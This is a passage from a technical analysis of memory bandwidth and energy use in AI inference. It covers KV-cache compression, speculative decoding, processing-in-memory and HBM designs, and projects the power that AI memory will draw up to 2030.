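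DeepSeek's recent models instead keep a compressed record of the whole text and full entries only for the most recent tokens. For a text of a million tokens, the cache of *DeepSeek-V4* is about 2% as large as that of a common design with shared heads and 16-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) also reuses the same stored keys and values across several layers and stores each number in 4 bits.

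The table compares cache size per token across models. The figures for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The last column gives the energy needed to read the whole cache once at 6.5 pJ per bit.

| Model | Cache per token (kB) | Energy per reading at 128,000 tokens (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 327 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 0.47 |
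| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 | 0.006 |

The values for the last two models exclude the entries for the most recent tokens, whose total size does not grow with the text. Apart from this omission, the values are upper limits, because these models read selected relevant entries instead of the full record.

The cache per token shrank about 80-fold between DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026, two models of similar size. No other model or hardware figure has improved as fast. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache reduces quality only marginally and that the new model outperforms its predecessor overall, though it still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

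Compressing the cache further can save little energy because the cache is already so small. At 128,000 tokens, reading it takes 0.006 J, compared with 0.03 J for reading each user's share of Kimi K2.6's weights on a full rack. Longer contexts could make the cache important again. *Heterogeneous Computing* reports that coding agents quickly build up contexts of 300,000 tokens, and some exceed a million. At a million tokens, reading DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache once would take up to 0.05 J.

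### Several tokens from one reading

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens each time the large model's weights are read from memory. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes an input text during prefill. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own choice, so each pass yields at least one token.

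Epoch AI estimates that the best current systems triple decode throughput this way at a given batch size. Prefill does not get faster, so the overall improvement is a factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI thinks most large providers already use the technique. If so, measurements of their services already include much of the gain.

With Nvidia's model, the gain depends on how well the drafter predicts the text. The drafter has 1.13 billion parameters and proposes seven tokens at a time. On a mixed set of 880 prompts, each pass yielded an average of 4.7 tokens when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 4.3 when it chose partly at random. Code is easier to predict than prose, so each pass yielded 5.7 tokens on programming tasks but only 3.7 on creative writing.

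If every drafted token were equally likely to be right, a yield of 4.7 tokens per pass would imply that each had about an 84% chance. At that rate, even a draft of unlimited length would yield only about six tokens per pass. Better drafters raise that chance gradually. In Nvidia's comparison on agent tasks, a newer design yielded 4.2 tokens per pass, while an earlier one yielded 3.7.

In a mixture of experts, a pass that checks eight tokens also reads more weights than a pass for a single token, because the eight tokens use different experts. By a rough calculation from Nvidia's published sizes, producing one token without a drafter requires reading about 4.8 gigabytes. A pass over eight tokens reads about 7.5 gigabytes, and the drafter adds nearly 1 gigabyte. At 4.25 tokens per pass, that is 2 gigabytes per token, a 2.4-fold saving. The calculation assumes that tokens are routed to experts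 independently and that each layer has about 370 experts, the middle of Nvidia's range. On a busy server, which reads almost all experts at every step anyway, the extra reading disappears.

Unlike batching, speculative decoding can reduce the energy per token spent reading each user's cache. The checking pass compares all the drafted tokens with the same stored keys and values, so one reading of the cache serves several tokens. With a text of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 uses 0.25 J of memory energy per token on a full rack. Producing three tokens per pass would reduce that to about 0.08 J.

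Speculative decoding nearly doubles the arithmetic per token, because the large model processes eight positions to gain four or five tokens. It helps only while memory is the bottleneck.

### Memory closer to the arithmetic

Most of the energy of a read goes into moving the bit, so the largest savings per bit come from shortening its path. Ma and Patterson distinguish two ways to do this. Processing-in-memory puts small arithmetic units on the DRAM die, next to the banks of cells. Processing-near-memory keeps the arithmetic on a separate die very close to the memory. They expect processing-in-memory to provide 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, and processing-near-memory 2 to 5 times.

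They nevertheless prefer the near-memory approach for data centres. Arithmetic units inside a DRAM die work only on the data in their own bank, so software would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data. Near-memory designs allow pieces about a thousand times larger. Logic made with the DRAM manufacturing process is also slow and power-hungry, and it takes up space that would otherwise hold memory.

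Mixture-of-experts models do not remove the first difficulty. An expert of Kimi K2.6 takes up 22 megabytes at 4 bits and would fit in one bank, but one token uses only 8 of a layer's 384 experts. With a single user, about 98% of the banks that hold experts would therefore be idle. To use the full bandwidth, engineers would have to spread each expert over many banks and collect the partial results.

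Ma and Patterson consider the in-memory approach more plausible for phones, which run smaller models for one user. Samsung has working chips that use it. According to ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each package has 16 gigabytes of LPDDR5X memory. Arithmetic units inside the memory banks can read 614 gigabytes per second, eight times what the package delivers to an outside processor. In Samsung's test with Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, output rose from 27 to 81 tokens per second.

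The threefold gain is well below eightfold, probably because the processor still has to send inputs to the memory, switch it between ordinary and arithmetic modes, and collect the results. The article includes no energy measurement, but if such memory reached the lower end of Ma and Patterson's range, a 7-billion-parameter model on a phone would need about 0.04 J per token for its weights instead of 0.2 J. Buyers may hesitate to depend on a single supplier for both memory and arithmetic. The standard for the next version, based on LPDDR6, was also not yet final.

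**Logic in the HBM base die.** An HBM stack has a logic die at the bottom, where designers could put arithmetic units. Ma and Patterson expect this to give the same bandwidth as ordinary HBM at a half to a third of the power. Part of that saving would have to come from outside the stack, because bits would still use most of the stack's energy on their way to the base die. The saving is plausible over the whole path from memory to arithmetic unit. In Karfakis and colleagues' model of the A100, the GPU's part of that path uses nearly two-thirds of the energy, so removing it entirely would cut the total by a factor of 2.8.

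**DRAM stacked directly on logic.** The start-up d-Matrix places its processor on top of custom DRAM, face to face, with thousands of short vertical connections between them. Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth* reports the company's figures for this design, called Raptor, as 32 gigabytes, 100 terabytes per second and 0.37 pJ per bit. It is unclear how much of the data's path the energy figure covers. In Adiletta and colleagues' model of HBM, activating the row and driving the interface alone take 0.43 pJ per bit.

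If Raptor's energy figure covers only the connection between the dies, it should be compared with the 0.3 to 0.5 pJ per bit of an HBM interface, and the advantage disappears. If it covers the whole read, Raptor uses about a ninth of HBM3E's 3.44 pJ per bit, but reading at full speed still takes about 300 watts.

Heat is the main difficulty with stacking, because DRAM cells lose their charge faster when warm. Raptor refreshes its cells every 4 milliseconds, eight times as often as usual, which the company says takes 1.4% of the bandwidth. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly and at low voltage. This is possible during decode, which needs little arithmetic for each byte read from memory.

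**HBM with less capacity.** Adiletta and colleagues observe that buyers pay for capacity they do not use. A system that read a whole model from HBM3E in one millisecond would need so many stacks that the model would fill only 2.7% of their capacity. Epoch AI's rack, with 6% of its memory in use, has a milder version of this problem. Adiletta and colleagues therefore remove the parts of a stack that add capacity without adding bandwidth. This shortens the wires and lowers the energy from 3.44 to 1.45 pJ per bit.

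The proposed stack, which no one has built, would hold only 768 megabytes and cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte, but it would provide five times as much bandwidth per dollar. In its designers' simulation of a complete system running Llama 3 405B, a somewhat larger version of the memory reduced total energy by a factor of 1.7 compared with HBM3E.

Groq and Cerebras designed chips to hold whole models in SRAM, but large models require too much chip area. Adiletta and colleagues note that a 70-billion-parameter model needs four of Cerebras's processors, each the size of a silicon wafer, or hundreds of Groq's chips. The companies later turned to external DRAM, gaining capacity but losing part of the energy advantage.

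**Flash stacked like HBM.** High-bandwidth flash helps with memory capacity but not with energy use. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a stack holds 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM4, but uses up to twice the energy per bit. Flash capacity is also still doubling every three years. SanDisk first proposed the design, and SK Hynix joined its development.

Flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes, and the processor has to read them in four-kilobyte pages, with a delay of microseconds. Stacked flash can therefore hold weights, which do not change while a model runs, but not the KV cache. Stacked flash could still save idle power if it lets a model fit on fewer processors.

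Computing inside the flash chips would avoid the energy-intensive transfer of data out of them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, modelled such a system for two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their design does all calculations in whole numbers, which flash chips can handle, and stores the cache as short codes that refer to a fixed dictionary, so the chip writes 15 times less data. They estimate that the system would use 2.7 times less energy than a DRAM system for short texts and 6.8 times less for long ones. Without such compression, wear is a concern. In one measurement they cite, a server wrote nearly 2 terabytes of cache a day, which would exhaust the rated life of an ordinary one-terabyte drive in about a year.

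The next table shows how many units of each memory would be needed to hold Kimi K3's 1,480 gigabytes of weights.

| Memory | Energy (pJ per bit) | Capacity per unit | Units for Kimi K3 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HBM4 | 3 to 6.7 | 48 GB | 31 | On sale |
| HBM4 with logic in the base die | 2 to 3 times less power | 48 GB | 31 | Research proposals |
| Samsung's in-memory LPDDR5X | not published | 16 GB | 93 | Working chips, product planned for 2026 |
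| Raptor 3D DRAM | 0.37 (maker's claim) | 32 GB | 47 | Announced design |
| Low-capacity HBM | 1.45 (modelled) | 0.77 GB | about 1,930 | Simulated |
| SRAM on Cerebras wafers | about 0.2 for a small block | at least 35 GB | about 40 | On sale, now with external DRAM |
| High-bandwidth flash | up to 6 | 512 GB | 3 | In development |

The table's capacity for a Cerebras wafer assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model on four wafers uses 16 bits per weight. Except for ordinary HBM, the designs that use the least energy per bit hold little data per unit, because a short path leaves little room for memory. A large model on such hardware has to be spread over many chips, and exchanging results between them also uses energy.

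In a data centre, more efficient memory access can save only the energy that memory uses. In the Kimi K2.6 example, reading HBM and moving the data across the GPU use 0.079 of the 0.113 J per token in decode, so the largest possible saving is 3.3-fold. Including the prefill energy for the accompanying input lowers that limit to 1.6-fold. DeepSeek has reduced prefill energy by redesigning its model, so that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. More efficient memory access could save far more on a phone, where memory uses almost all of the energy.

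### How long each gain lasts

Parameter counts grow every year, whereas most remedies work only once. If total parameters in the largest open models keep growing 60% a year while energy per bit falls 6%, and the number of bits per weight stays the same, one full reading of the weights takes about 1.5 times as much energy each year. A saving then offsets this many years of growth:

years = ln(saving) ÷ ln(1.5)

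| Remedy | Saving on weight reading | Years of growth offset |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 2 bits per weight | 2-fold | 1.7 |
| Speculative decoding, where not yet in use | up to 3-fold | 2.7 |
| Logic in the HBM base die | 2- to 3-fold | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Processing in memory | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5.7 |

These savings can multiply, so two-bit weights in memory that uses a fifth of the energy would give a tenfold reduction, or almost six years. But that combination requires a memory design that Ma and Patterson consider unsuitable for data centres, and a weight format that has so far noticeably reduced quality. After the switch to a new kind of memory, energy use would start lower but probably fall at a rate similar to that of ordinary DRAM, because the remaining wires and voltages are subject to the same limits.

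KV-cache compression is the exception: latent attention, sparse reading, sharing across layers and lower-precision numbers each gave a further reduction within a few years. But cutting the cache again would barely change total energy use in the most efficient models, because their weights now take more energy than their cache at common text lengths.

### Whether developers spend the savings on larger models

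Much of the memory saved so far has gone into larger models. *FengHuang* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-V3, with 8-bit weights, still needs nearly twice as much memory as GPT-3 did at 16 bits, because it has 3.8 times as many parameters. Moonshot used 4-bit weights and a smaller cache in a model with 2.8 times as many parameters as its previous large model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache, but its main network has 552 billion parameters, compared with 284 billion in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a separate memory for looking up stored knowledge holds another 196 billion.

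Nvidia's engineers found that storing the largest possible model in fewer bits works better than using a smaller model at higher precision, and the company recommends doing so. Experiments by Maskey and colleagues support this advice for a fixed amount of memory. A device with 24 gigabytes can then run a better model, but its memory is just as full, and for a dense model each token takes as much memory energy as before.

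Anyone who does not need a more capable model can still keep the savings. DeepSeek reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The count leaves out the newer model's separate knowledge memory. With that memory included, it has just under half as many parameters as V4-Pro, which came out less than a year earlier.

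## What the mismatch implies for power demand

If all the HBM in the AI chips shipped by early 2026 ran at full speed, it would draw about 3.6 gigawatts. In practice it probably draws between 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts, at most a few per cent of data centres' electricity use. By 2030 it could draw between about 3 and 30 gigawatts. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens people will use, and little from uncertainty about how fast memory will improve.

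### Three factors behind memory power

Memory power is the number of tokens generated per second, times the bits read per token, times the energy per bit. For growth rates this becomes

growth in memory power = growth in tokens × growth in bits per token ÷ growth in efficiency

Efficiency here means bits per joule. At the central rate, at which energy per bit falls 6% a year, efficiency grows 1.064-fold a year.

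Parameter counts affect only part of the second factor, the bits read per token. In the example of Kimi K2.6 on a rack with 869 users, each token requires reading 6.8 billion bits, of which 4.6 billion are the user's share of the weights and the rest is the KV cache. If total parameters grow 1.6-fold in a year while the cache and the number of users stay the same, bits per token grow 1.4-fold. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the cache makes up nearly nine-tenths of the traffic, so the same growth in parameters adds only 7%. A phone serves one user and reads only the active parameters, so its bits per token grow almost in proportion to them.

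Suppose the number of tokens grows 3.4-fold a year, model size grows 1.4-fold, and memory becomes 1.064 times as energy-efficient. Memory power then grows 3.4 × 1.4 ÷ 1.064, or about 4.5-fold. If models stay the same size, it grows 3.2-fold. If models grow and memory efficiency doesn't improve, it grows 4.8-fold, only slightly more than with the usual progress.

Xu and colleagues' 2018 comparison of parameters with memory efficiency covers the second and third factors but not the first. Leaving out the first is reasonable for a sensor that performs one task at a fixed rate, but in a data centre the number of tokens grows faster than the other two factors.

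### One chip

The most that a GPU's memory can draw is its bandwidth times the energy per bit. Nvidia lists 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the H200, and Nvidia lists 16 for a pair of GB200 GPUs, or 8 for each. At the 6.5 pJ per bit of the H200 stress test, one GB200 GPU's memory can draw

8 × 10¹² bytes per second × 8 bits × 6.5 × 10⁻¹² joules = 416 watts

The table repeats this for four GPUs, and for the 3 pJ per bit implied by Ma and Patterson's rough figures for HBM4. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives the GB300's power limit. For Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, the table divides the power of a 100-megawatt data centre by the 40,000 GPUs Nvidia puts in it, so the figure includes networking and other equipment.

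| GPU | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power limit (W) | Memory at 6.5 pJ/bit (W) | Share of limit | Memory at 3 pJ/bit (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4.8 | 700 | 250 | 36% | 115 |
| GB200 | 8 | 1,200 | 416 | 35% | 192 |
| GB300 | 8 | 1,400 | 416 | 30% | 192 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 2,500 (site) | 998 | 40% | 461 |

Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast as the GB200's. If energy per bit does not improve, that memory can draw nearly a kilowatt, more than an entire H200. Two years of efficiency gains would lower this to about 960 watts at the low rate, 880 at the central rate and 720 at the high rate. Keeping memory power at the GB200's 416 watts would require 2.7 pJ per bit, which would take 14 years to reach at the central rate and more than five at the high rate.

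Rubin may also get less than the usual benefit from its newer memory, because it runs that memory fast. Each of its eight stacks delivers 2.4 TB/s, 17% more than the HBM4 standard provides for, and the Zurich group projects that energy per bit rises with speed. Nvidia originally aimed for more bandwidth. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison from January, put it at about 22 TB/s, 2.74 times the GB300's, based on the specifications of the time. At 6.5 pJ per bit, that would have taken 1,140 watts.

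On a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, memory running at full speed would use about 40 megawatts at 6.5 pJ per bit and 18 at 3 pJ. The GPUs would seldom reach either figure, since a program that uses all the memory bandwidth usually leaves much of the arithmetic hardware idle, and vice versa. But memory and calculation share the same power limit, so any power used by memory is unavailable for calculation.

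### All the AI chips in the world

Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, about 300,000 times the data rate of global internet traffic. At full bandwidth, that memory would draw 3.6 gigawatts at 6.5 pJ per bit, or 1.7 gigawatts at 3 pJ per bit. The uncertainty in the bandwidth estimate has a much smaller effect, since Epoch AI's 90% interval of 68 to 75 million TB/s gives a range of only 3.5 to 3.9 gigawatts at 6.5 pJ per bit.

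Real use is lower because some shipped chips are still waiting for a building or a grid connection, and some older ones have been switched off. Training and prefill also leave much of the bandwidth unused. Even in decode, the GPUs in Epoch AI's benchmark comparison achieved only about 30% of their rated bandwidth.

Idle memory still draws between a tenth and a third of its full-load power, so power falls proportionally less than traffic. At 30% of rated traffic, memory therefore draws between 37% and 53% of its full-load power. That is 1.3 to 1.9 gigawatts at 6.5 pJ per bit, or 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts at 3 pJ per bit.

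Over a year, 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts comes to 5 to 17 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 International Energy Agency (IEA) report. Memory in AI chips therefore accounts for roughly 1% to 3.5% of data centres' electricity use.

A second estimate starts from the number of tokens processed. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, as in the Kimi K2.6 example, providers generate about 560 million output tokens per second. At 0.044 joules of memory energy per output token, memory would use only 25 megawatts. If every request had a context of 128,000 tokens, it would use about 140 megawatts.

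Even 140 megawatts is less than a quarter of the lowest hardware-based estimate. Training, research experiments, small batches, idle chips and models larger than Kimi K2.6 probably explain most of the difference, but no one has published measurements of how much each contributes. A forecast based on tokens alone therefore starts from a much smaller number than the power that memory draws today.

### How fast token use is growing

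Google's token count and Exponential View's total have both been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI treats them as imperfect proxies because outsiders don't know how large the models producing the tokens are, and a small model needs far less hardware per token than a large one.

Programmers' token use is another clue to how much demand could grow. Some engineers at Apple may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which implies roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Epoch AI multiplied such figures by the number of software engineers who use AI daily to get 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Memory uses 0.25 joules per token with a 128,000-token context, so it would draw between 50 megawatts and 1 gigawatt at those rates.

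Long contexts are becoming normal. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, report that long conversations between coding agents and models now dominate production traffic. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions, in which requests average about 27,000 input tokens. At that length, Kimi K2.6 needs about 0.076 joules of memory energy per output token on a full rack, 1.7 times as much as in the shorter example. Memory energy per token would barely rise for models with compressed caches, such as DeepSeek's latest.

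Supply is growing more slowly than use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell GPUs could generate 20 billion output tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6 when requests have 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million when they have 128,000. The second figure is probably too low for coding agents, because it assumes that the server processes the whole input again for each request, while over 95% of the input in the SemiAnalysis data is cached. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model size and context length.

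### Three scenarios to 2030

The table projects the memory power needed to generate the world's tokens in early 2030. It starts from the 25 megawatts of early 2026 and keeps the batch at 869 users and the context at 8,500 tokens. In the first scenario, models stay the size of Kimi K2.6. In the second, parameters grow 1.6-fold a year, like those of the largest open models, and in the third they grow 2.1-fold a year, the upper end of the range for closed models. Each year, tokens grow either 3.4-fold, in line with supply, or tenfold, in line with the demand proxies.

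| Tokens per year | Parameters per year | Low efficiency rate (GW) | Central rate (GW) | High rate (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4× | constant | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 3.4× | 1.6× | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 3.4× | 2.1× | 41 | 35 | 23 |
| 10× | constant | 230 | 190 | 130 |
| 10× | 1.6× | 1,100 | 910 | 610 |
| 10× | 2.1× | 3,100 | 2,600 | 1,700 |

Going from the low to the high efficiency rate changes the result 1.8-fold. Going from constant to fast-growing model size changes it about 13-fold, and going from 3.4-fold to tenfold token growth changes it 75-fold. A memory maker that doubled its pace of improvement would therefore make little difference to the world's electricity use by 2030.

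The power demands in the lower half of the table cannot be met. By the IEA's figures, world electricity use will average about 3,600 gigawatts in 2030, and in the last row AI memory alone would use between half and nearly all of that. Tenfold annual growth at a fixed model size therefore has to end within a few years, though some growth can continue if users move to smaller models, as Epoch AI expects.

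The second and third rows would also require more hardware than anyone is on course to build. Because larger models need more bits per token, the traffic from memory would have to grow about fivefold a year in the second row and 6.5-fold in the third. If traffic grows only 3.4-fold a year and parameters 1.6-fold, the number of tokens grows about 2.3-fold. When buyers already use all the bandwidth they can get, larger models reduce the number of tokens and leave memory power unchanged.

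Estimates based on hardware instead of tokens are much higher. If bandwidth kept growing 4.1-fold a year, memory would draw 800 gigawatts at full speed in early 2030, even with energy per bit falling 6% a year. This is not a forecast either, and growth has already slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If bandwidth grew 2.5-fold a year, memory would still draw 110 gigawatts at full speed, or between 40 and 60 gigawatts at 30% of rated traffic.

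### What the forecasts leave room for

The forecasts of data-centre electricity are far below these extrapolations, and they do not agree with one another.

| Forecaster | Published | Forecast for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2026 | 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 in 2025 |
| GlobalData | June 2026 | three times today's use by 2030 |
| Chinese industry report | September 2026 | 774 TWh in 2030 in China alone |
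| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | 2,354 TWh in 2035 |

The second forecast comes from Power Technology's *Global data centre power consumption to rise threefold by 2030, forecasts GlobalData* (2026) and the third from China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). If the Chinese and IEA figures are based on the same definition of data centres, they cannot both be right, because the Chinese figure would leave 176 TWh for the rest of the world, less than data centres outside China use today. The newest forecast, in BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), fits the IEA's better. Going from 950 TWh in 2030 to 2,354 TWh in 2035 would take growth of 20% a year, compared with the 14% a year that the IEA expects until 2030.

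These totals cover whole data centres and do not separate out memory. An earlier IEA report, as described in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, attributes about 60% of the electricity to servers, 5% to storage, 5% to networking and 7% to 30% to cooling. Storage here means disks and backup systems, while HBM is counted with processors under servers. Even Artificial Analysis's benchmark of GPU power under load measures the processor and its HBM together.

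The IEA's figures nevertheless imply an upper limit on memory's power draw. The agency expects total data-centre electricity use to rise by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030, and use by AI-focused data centres to triple. Tripling adds twice the starting amount, so AI-focused centres can have used at most about 230 TWh in 2025, unless use by other data centres falls. They would then use at most about 700 TWh in 2030, an average of 80 gigawatts. If memory could take up to 40% of that, as on Nvidia's Rubin site, it would draw at most 32 gigawatts.

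At the central efficiency rate, 32 gigawatts would support about 11 times the bandwidth of early 2026 if the hardware ran at full load. Bandwidth would then grow 1.8-fold a year, less than half the recent pace. The high efficiency rate raises this only to about 2-fold. So either bandwidth growth slows sharply before 2030, or the IEA's forecast is much too low.

Recent history gives some reason to doubt the forecast. The IEA estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that memory bandwidth is growing fourfold a year. More efficient chips can't explain the difference. The GB200 delivers 6.7 gigabytes per second for each watt of its power limit and the H200 delivers 6.9, so when a fleet moves from one to the other, its power needs grow roughly in proportion to its bandwidth. Part of the gap may arise because much of the equipment shipped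 in 2025 ran for only part of the year, and because the IEA's category may include many servers older than the boom.

Individual companies' power demand has grown much faster than the IEA's total. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Better hardware therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.3 a year, and the rest came from more electricity. A 2025 Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year. On that trend, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. If memory took the same share of power as in Rubin, it could draw 3.6 gigawatts, as much as all the AI memory shipped by early 2026 draws.

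But there are good reasons to expect a slowdown. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory among the bottlenecks that delay new data centres, along with gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. In June 2026, the consultancy Gartner warned that access to power, more than the supply of silicon, could limit data centres by 2030, as Amir (2026) reported in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*. The IEA sees a possible upside after 2030, once investment has relieved these shortages. Until then, it seems possible to say only that memory will draw between 3 and 30 gigawatts in total. The lower end is the power for the tokens alone at constant model size, and the upper end is the limit implied by the IEA's forecast.

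### Lee and Bruck's case for a physical cap

In "Data Gravity", Lee and Bruck argue that the growth of AI "may be capped not by algorithms but by physics." Lee works for the HBM producer SK Hynix, and Bruck is at the California Institute of Technology. Their argument rests on G, the energy needed to move data divided by the energy needed to compute with it. They argue that if G keeps rising, data movement will slow the growth of language models until it plateaus.

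The remedy they propose is to put computation next to the data, and they derive how much this saves. Let the energy of moving a bit grow with distance raised to the power β, and let the distance shrink from about a centimetre to about a micrometre. As long as G is smaller than the ratio of the two distances, the saving is at least

G^((β − 1) ÷ 2)

With β = 2 and G = 1,000, total energy falls at least 32-fold. The formula is correct for a workload that spends 1,000 times as much energy on moving data as on arithmetic, but it is unclear whether any workload does.

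Lee and Bruck use G for three different quantities. They define it as the energy to move one bit by one metre, divided by the energy of one operation. In the proof, G is the energy a whole workload uses for data movement, divided by the energy it uses for arithmetic. Their values of 200 to 1,000 for current systems compare one memory access with one multiplication, so those values don't account for the reuse of weights on a busy server.

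For Kimi K2.6 on a full rack, reading HBM and moving the data across the GPU take 0.079 joules per token in decode, and arithmetic takes up to 0.016. The ratio G that the proof requires is therefore about 5, or 15 if arithmetic takes only a third of that upper limit. With G = 5 and β = 2, the guaranteed saving is 2.2-fold, not 32-fold. On a phone, memory takes 0.2 joules and arithmetic 0.01, so G is about 20 and the guaranteed saving is 4.5-fold.

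Lee and Bruck's evidence from real hardware also shows smaller gains than the formula predicts. The French company UPMEM sells memory chips with small processors inside. By its own figures, an operation on a 64-bit number takes 170 pJ on these chips, against 3,010 pJ on an ordinary server. An independent evaluation that Lee and Bruck cite found that the chips saved only 11% to 20% of the energy for some database operations and used 58% more for others.

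The cost of energy is also far too low to stop anyone from using a large model. Decode takes about 0.113 joules per token in the same example, or about 0.2 including the accompanying prefill. At that rate, a million output tokens use 0.056 kilowatt-hours, which costs about half a cent at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Moonshot charges $4 for a million output tokens, according to Epoch AI. If real servers used ten times as much energy, electricity would still make up less than 2% of the price.

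The argument is right that memory power grows nearly as fast as memory traffic, because energy per bit falls so slowly. An operator with a fixed grid connection will therefore reach its limit sooner than if memory had improved as fast as arithmetic. But such limits come from the size of the connection and the supply of HBM, and both can grow with investment. Lee and Bruck also list their simplifying assumptions, including that they rely on published specifications rather than experiments.

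### Whether falling energy per task absorbs the growth

The opposite view is that efficiency is improving too quickly for the mismatch to matter much. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and that a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same time. Replacing every conventional internet search with such a query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' electricity consumption.

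Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If the energy for a given task fell tenfold, those centres did the equivalent of 15 times as much work. The IEA attributes the rise partly to new uses such as video generation, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

Almost none of the tenfold fall came from memory, whose energy per bit improves by about 6% a year. Other improvements, such as fuller batches and fewer bits per weight, can mostly be made only once, so a tenfold yearly improvement is unlikely to continue for long at a fixed model size.

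If tokens keep growing tenfold a year and electricity use only 1.5-fold, the energy per token must fall 6.7-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in four years, from 0.113 joules to 0.00006 joules. At the GB200's 0.12 pJ per operation, that is enough for about 480 million operations, the work of a model with 240 million active parameters, with nothing left for memory. Faster progress in arithmetic efficiency might triple that number, but Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters. Efficiency can therefore absorb four years of tenfold annual growth only if most tokens come from very small models.

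Nvidia's claims for Rubin show where large gains can come from in the meantime. Nvidia projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 when running a version of Kimi K2 with 32,000 input and 8,000 output tokens. If the GB200 already ran full batches, this would be impossible without reading fewer bits, because a tenth of 0.113 joules is less than a third of the energy needed to read HBM. The projection applies to "highly interactive" use, in which each user receives tokens quickly and batches are therefore small.

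Suppose each user receives 200 tokens per second, which gives the rack 5 milliseconds per step, and GPUs reach 30% of their rated bandwidth. A GB200 rack can then read 864 gigabytes per step. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves enough for the caches of about 310 users. A Rubin rack can read 2,100 gigabytes and serve about 1,360 users, or 4.4 times as many. Memory traffic per token falls by almost half, because more users share each read of the weights. The Rubin rack's advantage grows at higher speeds, because the GB200 rack then uses nearly all its bandwidth on weights. The gain would be much smaller for users who can wait, because they already share large batches.

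Epoch AI expects the gap between demand and supply to raise prices first. The largest models would become more expensive and be used for the most valuable work, such as programming, while everyday users would move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours. If Epoch AI is right, the mismatch will limit access to large models before it raises electricity use to the levels in the lower half of the scenario table.

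### Devices with a fixed power budget

A phone's power budget is fixed, so at a given speed the bits it reads per token can grow only as fast as efficiency does. The model in the earlier example, with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits, draws about 2 watts of memory power at ten tokens per second. By early 2030, the same 2 watts would support 7.6 billion parameters at the low efficiency rate, 9 billion at the central rate and 13.4 billion at the high rate. The largest of these models would need 67 gigabytes per second, more than a single LPDDR5 module delivers today.

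Smaller devices can spare much less power for memory. With 0.1 watt for memory, a watch or a pair of glasses could read about 1.4 billion bits per token at ten tokens per second, enough for a model with 360 million parameters at 4 bits each. At the central rate, the model could grow to about 460 million parameters by 2030.

Two changes in the models help these devices more than better memory does. The first is the mixture of experts, which fully benefits a device with one user. With speculative decoding, Nvidia's Nemotron model for personal computers reads about 2 gigabytes per token, although it has 74 billion parameters. On low-power memory at 7 pJ per bit, those reads take 0.11 joules per token, about half as much as the dense model with 7 billion parameters needs. But Nemotron takes up 22 gigabytes, so a phone with 16 gigabytes of memory cannot hold it.

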